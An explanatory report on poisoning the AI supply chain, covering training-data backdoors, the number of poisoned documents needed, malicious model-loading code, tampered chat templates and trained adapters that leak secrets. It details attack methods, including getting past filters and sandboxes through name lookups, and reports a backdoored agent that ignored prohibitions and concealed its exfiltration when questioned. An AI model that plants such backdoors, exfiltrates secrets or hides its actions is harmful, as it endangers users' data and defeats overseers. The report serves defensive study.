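# Poisoned models and datasets in the AI supply chain, and how far buying from several suppliers protects

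## What is the supply chain of an AI system, and what does it mean to poison it?

The supply chain of an AI system consists of all the parts it needs that other people made, together with the people who made them. Ordinary software has a supply chain too, since most programs rely on libraries that strangers wrote. An AI system also needs models, datasets and specialised development platforms, which bring new kinds of attack (*Securing the AI Supply Chain*, 2025). Poisoning the chain means altering one of these parts so that the finished system does something its owner did not ask for and will probably not notice. A *supplier* is whoever provides a model, dataset or component that another party builds on, and everything the supplier itself depends on is *upstream*.

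### From web page to coding assistant

A company might want an assistant that reads its programmers' code, suggests the next lines and answers questions. Most companies can't afford to train a large language model from scratch, so this one downloads an existing model. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a modest amount of code that uses them to predict text. The supply chain begins with the data that a developer used to compute those weights.

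Most of that data comes from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Nobody reads all of that text, and the people who write the pages and own the sites control what it contains and can change it. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses instead of stored copies, so a new owner of a listed site can change what later downloaders receive.

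The developer then runs pretraining, which adjusts the weights until the model predicts the collected text well. This produces a *base model*, which others adapt for their own use. The developer controls the training code and chooses the sources, but it can control their content only by removing what its filters detect.

The next stage is *post-training*, which covers all training after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that do well on automatic tests. The developer usually runs this stage as well, but the examples and ratings may come from many contributors or from another model. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so whoever made the teacher becomes one of the student's upstream suppliers, perhaps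 without knowing it.

The developer uploads the result to a *model hub*, a site where anyone can download models and datasets. Hugging Face, one of the most popular, hosts more than 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). The hub controls storage, accounts and any scanning. Other users upload their own versions of the same model, which may be compressed to fit on smaller machines, fine-tuned, or blended with another model. The company may well pick a compressed copy that a volunteer made. Its assistant then has a longer *lineage*, the chain of models and data from which a model descends, and the volunteer has had control of every weight in that copy.

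Several smaller parts come with the weights or soon after. An adapter, often made by a third party, is a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model, say for one programming language. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each a number. The chat template arranges a programmer's question and the company's standing instructions into the format used in post-training. Whoever assembled the download controls the tokenizer and the template, and few buyers inspect either. Volunteers or companies maintain the software libraries that load and run the model, and these libraries depend on hardware drivers.

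The company controls only the last step, when it connects the assistant to its own code and decides what the assistant may do there. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) puts the number of parties that contribute to some production models in the dozens. The company may never have dealt directly with any of them.

### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

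*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to describe the supply-chain threat to neural networks. It showed that when a user pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a finished one, a dishonest trainer can supply a network that passes the user's tests but misbehaves on inputs the trainer chooses. The paper also coined the phrase "model supply chain", by analogy with physical products.

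The main example in "BadNets" was a network that reads US traffic signs. The researchers added copies of its training images in which the signs bore a small yellow square, and labelled the stop signs in those copies as speed limits. The trained network mistook 90.3% of stop signs with the square for speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed limit with 95% confidence.

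*Data poisoning* means placing material in training data to change what the trained model does. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger* (here, the yellow square). The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour, here 90.3%. Data poisoning can also make a model worse overall without creating a backdoor. An attacker who can edit the weights directly can add a backdoor without touching the training data. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning.

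An attack's success rate means little unless it is compared with how often an honest network misreads the same inputs. In a variant of the experiment, the attack aimed only to make the network misread any sign with the square on it. The honest network's accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the square, where the backdoored network scored 1.3%. The honest network therefore misread 18% of the signs with the square. Accounting for those errors hardly matters when the gap is this wide, but for a weaker attack they could make up much of the reported success.

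In the scenario that Gu and colleagues set out, the user keeps back some labelled images and accepts the network if its accuracy on them reaches a set level. This test misses the backdoor because the user does not know the trigger, so none of the images contains it. Two networks that differ only on triggered inputs will get the same score, however many ordinary images the user adds. The coding assistant is even harder to test, because its trigger could be a phrase in a comment or the name of a library, and no test suite can cover every phrase. Vassilev and colleagues mention that poisoning could make code-suggestion models propose insecure code.

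Gu and colleagues also retrained their backdoored network to read Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. Its accuracy on signs with the trigger was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained from a clean one, and it fell to 45.1% when they strengthened the backdoor before retraining. Following common practice at the time, they retrained only the last layers and left alone the earlier ones, which held the neurons that responded to the trigger. The result shows that a backdoor can survive limited retraining, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a buyer retrains every weight.

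### Malicious code, learned behaviour and ordinary defects

News reports about "malicious models" often confuse two faults that have little in common. One is the *load-time attack*, in which malicious code runs when someone opens a model's files. Digregorio and colleagues explain that some file formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, store a model as code objects, so opening a file can run whatever code its author put inside. Formats that describe the model as plain data are safer, but the team still found six previously unknown flaws in loading features that their makers promoted as secure. Each flaw let an attacker run arbitrary code. A load-time attack harms the computer, from which the code may steal passwords or files, while the model itself may work perfectly.

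Behaviour learned in the weights involves no such code. The file can use the safest format available and pass every malware scan, because it contains only numbers of the expected kind. The harm comes later, and only if somebody acts on what the model writes. For example, a programmer might accept a suggestion from the coding assistant that has a security hole in it.

The assistant might also suggest insecure code because it learned from public repositories, which are full of insecure code. This is an ordinary defect that nobody intended, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy because it covers only attacks. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply in practice, since the same bad suggestion can have either origin and the weights don't show whether anyone intended it. An ordinary defect tends to appear in testing at a fairly steady rate, whereas an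 attacker chooses a trigger so that testing will miss it.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads while in use. This is also a separate problem, because it doesn't change the supplied parts.

### Who could do it, and what each can reach

The attacker with the least access is an outsider who posts text on the web. They can influence only the training data, not how training proceeds, and they cannot be sure that a developer will collect their page or keep it after filtering. But they need nobody's permission, a small share of poisoned data can be enough, and the same page may end up in several developers' datasets.

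Someone who uploads a model to a hub has far more control but a smaller reach. The uploader decides every byte of the package, can include a backdoor, code that runs when the model loads, or both, and can test the backdoor until it works reliably. The package can be a whole model or just an adapter. The security framework from the network-equipment company Cisco (2025) lists malicious adapters and merged models among supply-chain threats. But the uploader has to wait for somebody to choose the package, and reaches only those who do and those who build on their work.

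Insiders already have the access that the uploader wants. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe an insider as someone with privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings. An insider at the base model's developer could change training data or weights before release, and the poisoned model would be released under a trusted name. An intruder who steals an employee's credentials can do much the same.

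The supplier itself can tamper with anything it makes. Gu and colleagues assume a dishonest trainer who can alter the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the finished network has the structure the user specified and meets the accuracy the user expects. A commercial supplier has a great deal to lose if anyone finds out, which gives buyers some protection, though perhaps not much if a government is pressuring the supplier to tamper.

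### Why software checks carry over only in part

Much of this is familiar from software security. Cisco counts 22 types of supply-chain threat. Seven concern files and their formats, five concern dependencies and distribution, and only five concern changes to training data, weights or adapters. Established methods work reasonably well against tampered files and compromised downloads when people use them.

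In 2017 people often did not check that a model they downloaded was the file its publisher had released. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, which offered 39. A buyer can check a file by computing its checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, and comparing it with the published value. The team found that 22 entries had no checksum. For one popular model, the published checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. The team suspected an honest oversight. They urged repositories to require digital signatures. Such tools now exist. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation and a standard "bill of materials" for listing the components of a machine-learning system.

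A valid signature shows that a model file is the one its supplier released. The signature is still valid if the model was backdoored before the supplier signed it. It also covers only that exact file, so a company that compresses the model or merges in an adapter runs weights that nobody signed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that there is no efficient cryptographic way to tie claims about training data to the resulting model. It can also be hard to establish which earlier model a model was derived from. Developers can put an identifying watermark into a model's outputs, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that current watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging.

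A backdoor is harder to find in a model than in ordinary software because people can read code but not weights. A programmer who suspects a library can look for the line that checks for a special input, though reviewers do miss such lines. A backdoored network has no such line. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present, but they did so by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the trigger. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot make that comparison.

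Vassilev and colleagues therefore conclude that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods. In the meantime, they suggest treating any model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage it could do. The company with the coding assistant still needs to know whether it can detect a poisoned part's hidden behaviour or train it away. If it can't, it needs to know whether having several suppliers helps when those suppliers may have used the same web pages, base models and libraries.

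## How much poisoned training data does it take to plant hidden behaviour?

The threat from outsiders who post poisoned text on the web depends heavily on how much text they need. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. In experiments by Yiming Zhang and colleagues in 2024, for instance, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. Large models train on more text than small ones, so if the required percentage stays the same, an attacker has to write more to poison a larger model. The amount needed for the largest models looked unrealistic.

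### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data, and ran each version with three different random seeds.

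Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears in a prompt. The team compared the perplexity of each model's responses to 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

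The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published a summary with training curves showing that the number of poisoned documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. With 250 documents, the 2-billion model began to write gibberish about 45% of the way through training, the 7- and 13-billion models at 55 to 60%, and the 600-million model at about 75%. Because the team had scattered the documents evenly, these points correspond to roughly 110, 140 to 150, and 190 poisoned documents. The smallest model also ended with the weakest effect, an increase of about 240 compared with 400 or more for the others. If clean text diluted the poison, the largest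 model should have learned last, but the smallest did. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the minimum may well be lower than 250.

### Why a count and a percentage lead to opposite conclusions

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, or about one token in 620,000.

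The table compares the two assumptions, using documents of the same average length. The last row uses the 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier for a very large model. Nobody has publicly tested poisoning at that scale, so that row is an extrapolation.

| Training data | Documents needed if an attack takes 0.1% of tokens | Share of tokens if 250 documents are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
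| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens | about 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

Each larger generation of models is harder to poison if an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, larger models are easier targets, because the attacker's work stays the same while the developer collects text from more places that the attacker can reach.

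Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution of the poisoned data because they learn from fewer examples. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make a model unlearn what comes after the trigger.

The team checked the result on a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a published, half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. After the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded at similar rates, whatever the percentage of poison.

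The number needed did depend on how the team spread the poison. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and when the team put more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poison in total, probably because the model needs a certain number of updates that include some poison. When entire batches were poisoned, a high success rate took four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,100 examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one backdoor and one way of spreading the poison.

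The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where they might come from a dishonest contractor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. They also taught the language switch to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

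They then fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results: success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k), where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. Under the matching formula for Llama, the increase is about three. The team warns that other formulas might fit equally well, so the exact figures should be given little weight. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, made a bigger difference. When the team cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

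### Limits of the 250-document result

The two pretraining backdoors, which made a model output gibberish or change language, were simple. The team chose them because it could measure them during pretraining, but other backdoors could do a buyer more harm. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training, and that nobody knows whether the same dynamics hold for such behaviour. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

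The team put its documents straight into the training data, so the documents never had to pass a developer's filters. Long runs of random tokens are probably among the easier kinds of text to filter out.

After Pythia had learned to switch language, at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text also slowly reduced the attack success rate. The pace varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers brought the rate almost to zero, but those examples targeted the hidden behaviour directly. A developer who doesn't know what the behaviour is can't target it as precisely. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. A later section covers whether a buyer can remove a backdoor from a finished model.

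### What a percentage still predicts

The percentage of poisoned data does seem to affect how much the poison damages a model's performance on ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on data that contained different shares of gibberish or language-switching poison. They measured perplexity only on clean text, so their results don't show how often a trigger works. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to each model at a given stage of training.

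That is odd, because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on clean data brings a model close to a minimum of its error, where small changes to the weights have little effect. A small share ε of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the minimum the error rises with the square of that distance, so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth training problem of this kind allows only whole-number powers, generally 2, so a fractional exponent needs another explanation.

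Their explanation is that language is heavy-tailed, meaning that much of what there is to learn comes from rare examples. If training caps the influence of any single example at τ, raising the cap reduces the error from information lost in rare clean examples, which shrinks as τ^(−b), but increases the error from poisoned examples, which grows as ε·τ^g. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(b+g)), and each is then proportional to ε^(b/(b+g)). Because the damage is proportional to the square of the error, a = 2b/(b+g), which is always below 2 and need not be a whole number.

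In a simplified regression problem that the team can solve exactly, the exponent also depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. For one choice of tail, it is 1 when clean data is ample and 0.5 when there are only a few clean examples per parameter. Cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. To apply this to language models, the team treats limited training time as the cap, which requires assumptions it describes as still open.

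This doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because the two studies measure different things. Clean and poisoned documents both shape a model's ordinary predictions, so it makes sense that the share of poison matters there, but only documents that contain the trigger teach the model what to do after it. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and they warn that their law may not hold for very small shares.

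A drop in quality is unlikely to alert a developer to a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned Pythia models on standard benchmarks, and its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's.

### Getting poisoned text into a training set

An attacker who has written 250 documents still has to get a developer to collect them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that this could be cheap. Some web domains listed in large datasets of captioned images had expired, so anyone could buy them. For about $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets. They also studied Wikipedia, which developers often copy from periodic snapshots. A malicious edit can end up in a snapshot even if volunteers undo it soon afterwards. Souly and colleagues cite the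 team's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and report that six adopted the integrity checks they recommended. The publisher lists a checksum beside each web address, and the downloader discards any file that has changed. This protects against sites that change hands later, but it doesn't help if the file was already poisoned when the publisher first recorded it.

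Text datasets mostly avoid the problem of lapsed addresses because their publishers work from stored copies of web pages. But many of those pages have comment sections, where strangers can write. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies all the documents in the open datasets DCLM and FineWeb and 97% of those available for Dolma 3. The same poisoned page could therefore reach several developers at once.

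Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. The planted text survived conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Rule-based, language and quality filters were then applied in turn, and passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them. Together, the three filters let through 5.5%. The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try to poison about 190,000, which the team considers feasible with automated posting.

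If an attacker tried to plant a comment on every page in the archive, 0.13% of documents would end up with one. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

The estimate has weaknesses, most of which Graf and colleagues acknowledge. They posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection would block some attempts, and they tested only one set of filters. They also take their target of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments amount to about 9,400 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens in the earlier experiment. The calculation shows that comments can get into training data, but not that 250 of them would be enough to plant hidden behaviour.

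Whether poison gets into the training data also depends on the kind of text and where the attacker puts it. Graf and colleagues found that paid advertisements don't work, because the crawler and text-extraction tools don't capture the advertisement's own text. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, this removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. The documents Souly and colleagues used might therefore not have survived such a pipeline, though plausible prose often would. The filters judge each page as a whole, without separating an article from the comments below it. Graf and colleagues suggest that publishers strip out comments or filter them separately.

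### What remains after post-training

To see what such comments would do, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted claims favouring one brand over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The claims involved no trigger, so the result is a general bias rather than a backdoor. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. With 0.1% poisoned data, the largest model favoured the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size.

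The team reports poison as a percentage of training data, but its results before instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on example conversations) fit the absolute number of poisoned tokens fairly well. That number can be calculated because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poison trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, the two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Models that differ elevenfold in size responded about equally to similar amounts of poison. Some other pairs match less closely, but the general pattern supports Souly and colleagues' finding for a kind of poisoning they did not test.

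The team then instruction-tuned every model on clean conversations, which weakened the effect of the poison. Of the models that had seen 0.1% poison, the 65-million-parameter one kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, and the 1.3-billion-parameter one kept only 2.6 of 19.0. The amount of poison no longer made a clear difference in the largest model, whose remaining shift was 2.3 points at 0.001% poison and 2.6 at 0.1%. A developer might reasonably conclude that ordinary post-training removes most of the effect, and more of it in larger models.

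Hu, Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They studied agents, models that issue commands to a computer as well as write text. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can replace that program at any time, one backdoor could serve many purposes.

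The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker having to put it there.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with the file-path trigger and on 10.5% with the rare string. Models that had seen no poison never issued it. The team defends this measure by arguing that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times. However, an average chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% score, and about 0.35% would be enough to produce the 10.5% score.

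Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Supervised fine-tuning, the first post-training stage, raised it to 92.0%, and it stayed at about that level through two further stages.

Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three trained on the same amount of clean text, so this comparison shows the effect of model size alone and doesn't test whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage of the training data matters.

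The two 2026 studies may conflict less than they seem to. Graf and colleagues planted a preference that shows up in ordinary answers, which chat training can easily disturb, whereas the agents' training data presumably contained few if any examples of the trigger. The form of the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitated conversations with an agent with others that stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the imitated conversations achieved 3.2% and the prose 92.7%. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were also short question-and-answer exchanges, the kind of poison that clean post-training mostly removed in the agent study. The largest model in one study was about a third the size of the largest in the other, and no experiment has yet varied model size, behaviour and form of poison together.

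The agent study also gives some idea of how far the 250-document result carries over to more harmful behaviour. A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 of the team's short documents. Hu and colleagues lowered the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, using a single run at each level. The run with 0.1% poison scored 20.0%, about twice the average over three runs. The run with 2,500 documents scored 1.4% and the run with 50,000 scored 0.8%, so differences at the low end are mostly noise.

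Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make every model in the 2025 study write gibberish. Here a similar volume left a backdoor that persisted but was barely detectable after 32 attempts. The team saw no sign that the effect of model size was levelling off at 4 billion parameters. But for this kind of behaviour, at the sizes tested so far, an attacker who wants reliable results seems to need far more than a few hundred documents.

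The hidden command was also the same every time, so a monitor could look for it before it runs. The company with the coding assistant might worry more about a model that writes a different security flaw into each program it edits. Hu and colleagues did not try to plant such behaviour, and they leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could do so as durably.

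## How do downloaded models carry hidden behaviour, and what has been found so far?

An attacker who uploads a poisoned model to a hub avoids the filters and later training that hinder attacks through poisoned web pages, and can hide something harmful in any part of the download.

Common advice to buyers is to choose safetensors, a Hugging Face format that stores weights as plain numbers. The table shows how much that helps.

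| Part of the download | When it acts | What it can reach | Does safetensors stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file in a format that can hold code, such as pickle | When someone opens the file | Everything the user's account can reach on that computer | Yes |
| Custom loading code | When the model loads, and for as long as it runs | The same, plus any data the buyer trains on | No, the code is in a separate file |
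| Tokenizer and chat template | On every prompt | The text the model reads, and through it the user or the model's tools | No, they are not part of the weights |
| Adapter | On opening, if the file holds code; otherwise when the combined model runs | The computer in the first case, the model's output in the second | Only the first case |
| Weights | When the trigger appears | Whatever people or programs do with the output | No |

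### Code that runs when a model loads

When someone opens a malicious pickle file, it can do anything on their computer that they could do themselves. Several of those found on Hugging Face contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

In 2024 the security company JFrog found roughly 100 uploads to Hugging Face that ran hidden code when someone loaded them, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a copy of an Ars Technica article. Most seemed to be harmless experiments by researchers or curious users. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face* reports that JFrog judged ten to be malicious.

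Scanners on the hub look for such files but miss some. Another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models with reverse shells that had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The hub's scanner had not flagged them because the files were deliberately malformed. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes another file, for which the hub showed no warning. It was in an older container format that the loading library could read but the scanners could not.

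It is often unclear whether such uploads are attacks. Help Net Security mentions signs that researchers made the two models from 2025, which looked more like tests of a technique than attempts to attract victims. But JFrog points out that researchers' payloads are usually harmless, whereas these opened a real connection to someone else's computer.

A safetensors file can't carry out this attack, but it contains only the weights, and a computer also needs code to use them. The standard libraries include that code for well-known designs, but a model with a new design often comes with its own, which the user has to permit through a setting called "trust_remote_code". In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face need this permission.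 They also cite a study that counted more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically, across five platforms, none of which isolates that code from the rest of the computer.

The team then showed how such code could steal secrets from a company that fine-tunes a model on private data without an internet connection. Their code made the model memorise secrets in the data, such as passwords for online services, which an attacker could later extract by asking the deployed model the right questions. In the standard set-up, the attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets character for character. Disconnecting the training computer doesn't prevent this theft, because the secrets leave later in the model's answers.

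The permission setting has also failed. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reported flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that mostly generate images, that let a malicious repository run code even when the user had not allowed it. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so code could run without passing the check. Diffusers has about 200,000 installs a day.

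According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the flaws scored between 7.5 and 8.8 on the standard ten-point severity scale. The researchers reported the first two on 19 March 2026, Hugging Face fixed all the known variants on 1 May, and the researchers published their account on 27 July. They also found a similar flaw in transformers, another Hugging Face library. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attack that used any of these flaws, so they are evidence of weak protection, not of an actual attack. Anyone who still runs an old version of diffusers remains exposed.

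### Instructions that the user never sees

The chat template, which formats each conversation for the model, is a small program. Software that runs models locally, such as llama.cpp, usually executes the template in a restricted environment, so it cannot open files or connect to the internet. But it can still add sentences to the conversation. The chat window does not show them, and the model treats them as instructions from the user or the company running the model.

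Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack in July 2025 for GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights, tokenizer and template into one file for use on ordinary computers. An attacker can take a legitimate model, change only its template and upload it again. Because the weights are unchanged, no test of them can detect the attack. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports that the company and researchers at Fujitsu later tried the attack on 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them.

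A template can also contain a backdoor that adds instructions only when a message includes a certain phrase. Such backdoors are much easier to find than backdoors learned in training, because a person can read the template and see the phrase, provided they check the template in the downloaded file. Pillar Security found that an attacker could make the hub's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one.

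Tokenizers, which use a table to match words to numbers, have received less attention. Someone who changed the table could make the model read something different from what the user typed. None of the incidents described below involved such a change.

Models in safetensors format have templates too, stored in a separate file. Changing the format of the weights therefore does nothing about hidden instructions.

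### Behaviour learned in adapters and weights

An uploader can also train the hidden behaviour into the model, and recent demonstrations suggest that this is cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, altered an open-weight model so that it wrote code with a serious security hole, which would let an attacker run commands on any computer that used the code. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reported that she needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100.

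She had first trained a model to do something harmless, switching between JavaScript coding conventions even after users had told it not to. She also found larger models easier to compromise, which fits the results of Hu and colleagues for poisoned pretraining data. However, Digital Trends does not report success rates, model sizes, or whether the insecure code appeared all the time or only after a trigger. If it appeared all the time, ordinary testing would have a good chance of exposing it.

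Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned web documents to get an agent that often issued a malicious command. Someone who uploads a model can plant hidden behaviour with far fewer examples, probably because those examples come last in the model's training.

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, describe a more complete attack. The two JFrog researchers trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Training took about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max. When the adapted model had access to a command line, it began each conversation by sending a secret from its environment, such as a password for an online service, to a server the researchers controlled. It then answered the user's question as usual.

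The trigger in this attack is access to a command line, so no user has to type a trigger phrase. A buyer who tries the model in an ordinary chat window sees a normal assistant. The hidden behaviour begins only after the buyer connects the model to tools, which may be after testing has finished.

The researchers ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can touch. A firewall blocked all internet traffic except the lookups that turn site names into addresses, but the secret still got out. They also tried system prompts that explicitly forbade the behaviour. The model sent the secret in all 20 trials. In ten more trials, they asked the model what it had done, and it never disclosed the command.

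The results show that the attack works reliably in this set-up, but the samples are too small to give precise rates. A model that obeyed the prohibition 14% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of ignoring it in all 20 trials. A model that confessed a quarter of the time would have a similar chance of never confessing in ten trials.

The attack also depends on how the buyer runs the agent. The software around the model must execute the model's first command without asking anyone, the agent must be able to reach a secret, and lookups must be able to leave the sandbox. When the researchers restricted lookups to an approved list, the secret stayed in the sandbox and the refused lookups revealed the attack. The company with the coding assistant could require approval for that first command, keep secrets out of the agent's reach and restrict lookups, even without knowing whether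 its model has a backdoor.

Haryati and Zychlinski cite a similar demonstration by ProjectDiscovery, another security company, in which a coding agent running on an altered model stole passwords from a project's files when a trigger phrase appeared. Training the model cost less than $50, and the attack reportedly worked every time the phrase was present and never without it.

Haryati and Zychlinski packaged their backdoor as a safetensors adapter, and the format does not prevent this. Adapters are easy to share, and users often merge several into one model.

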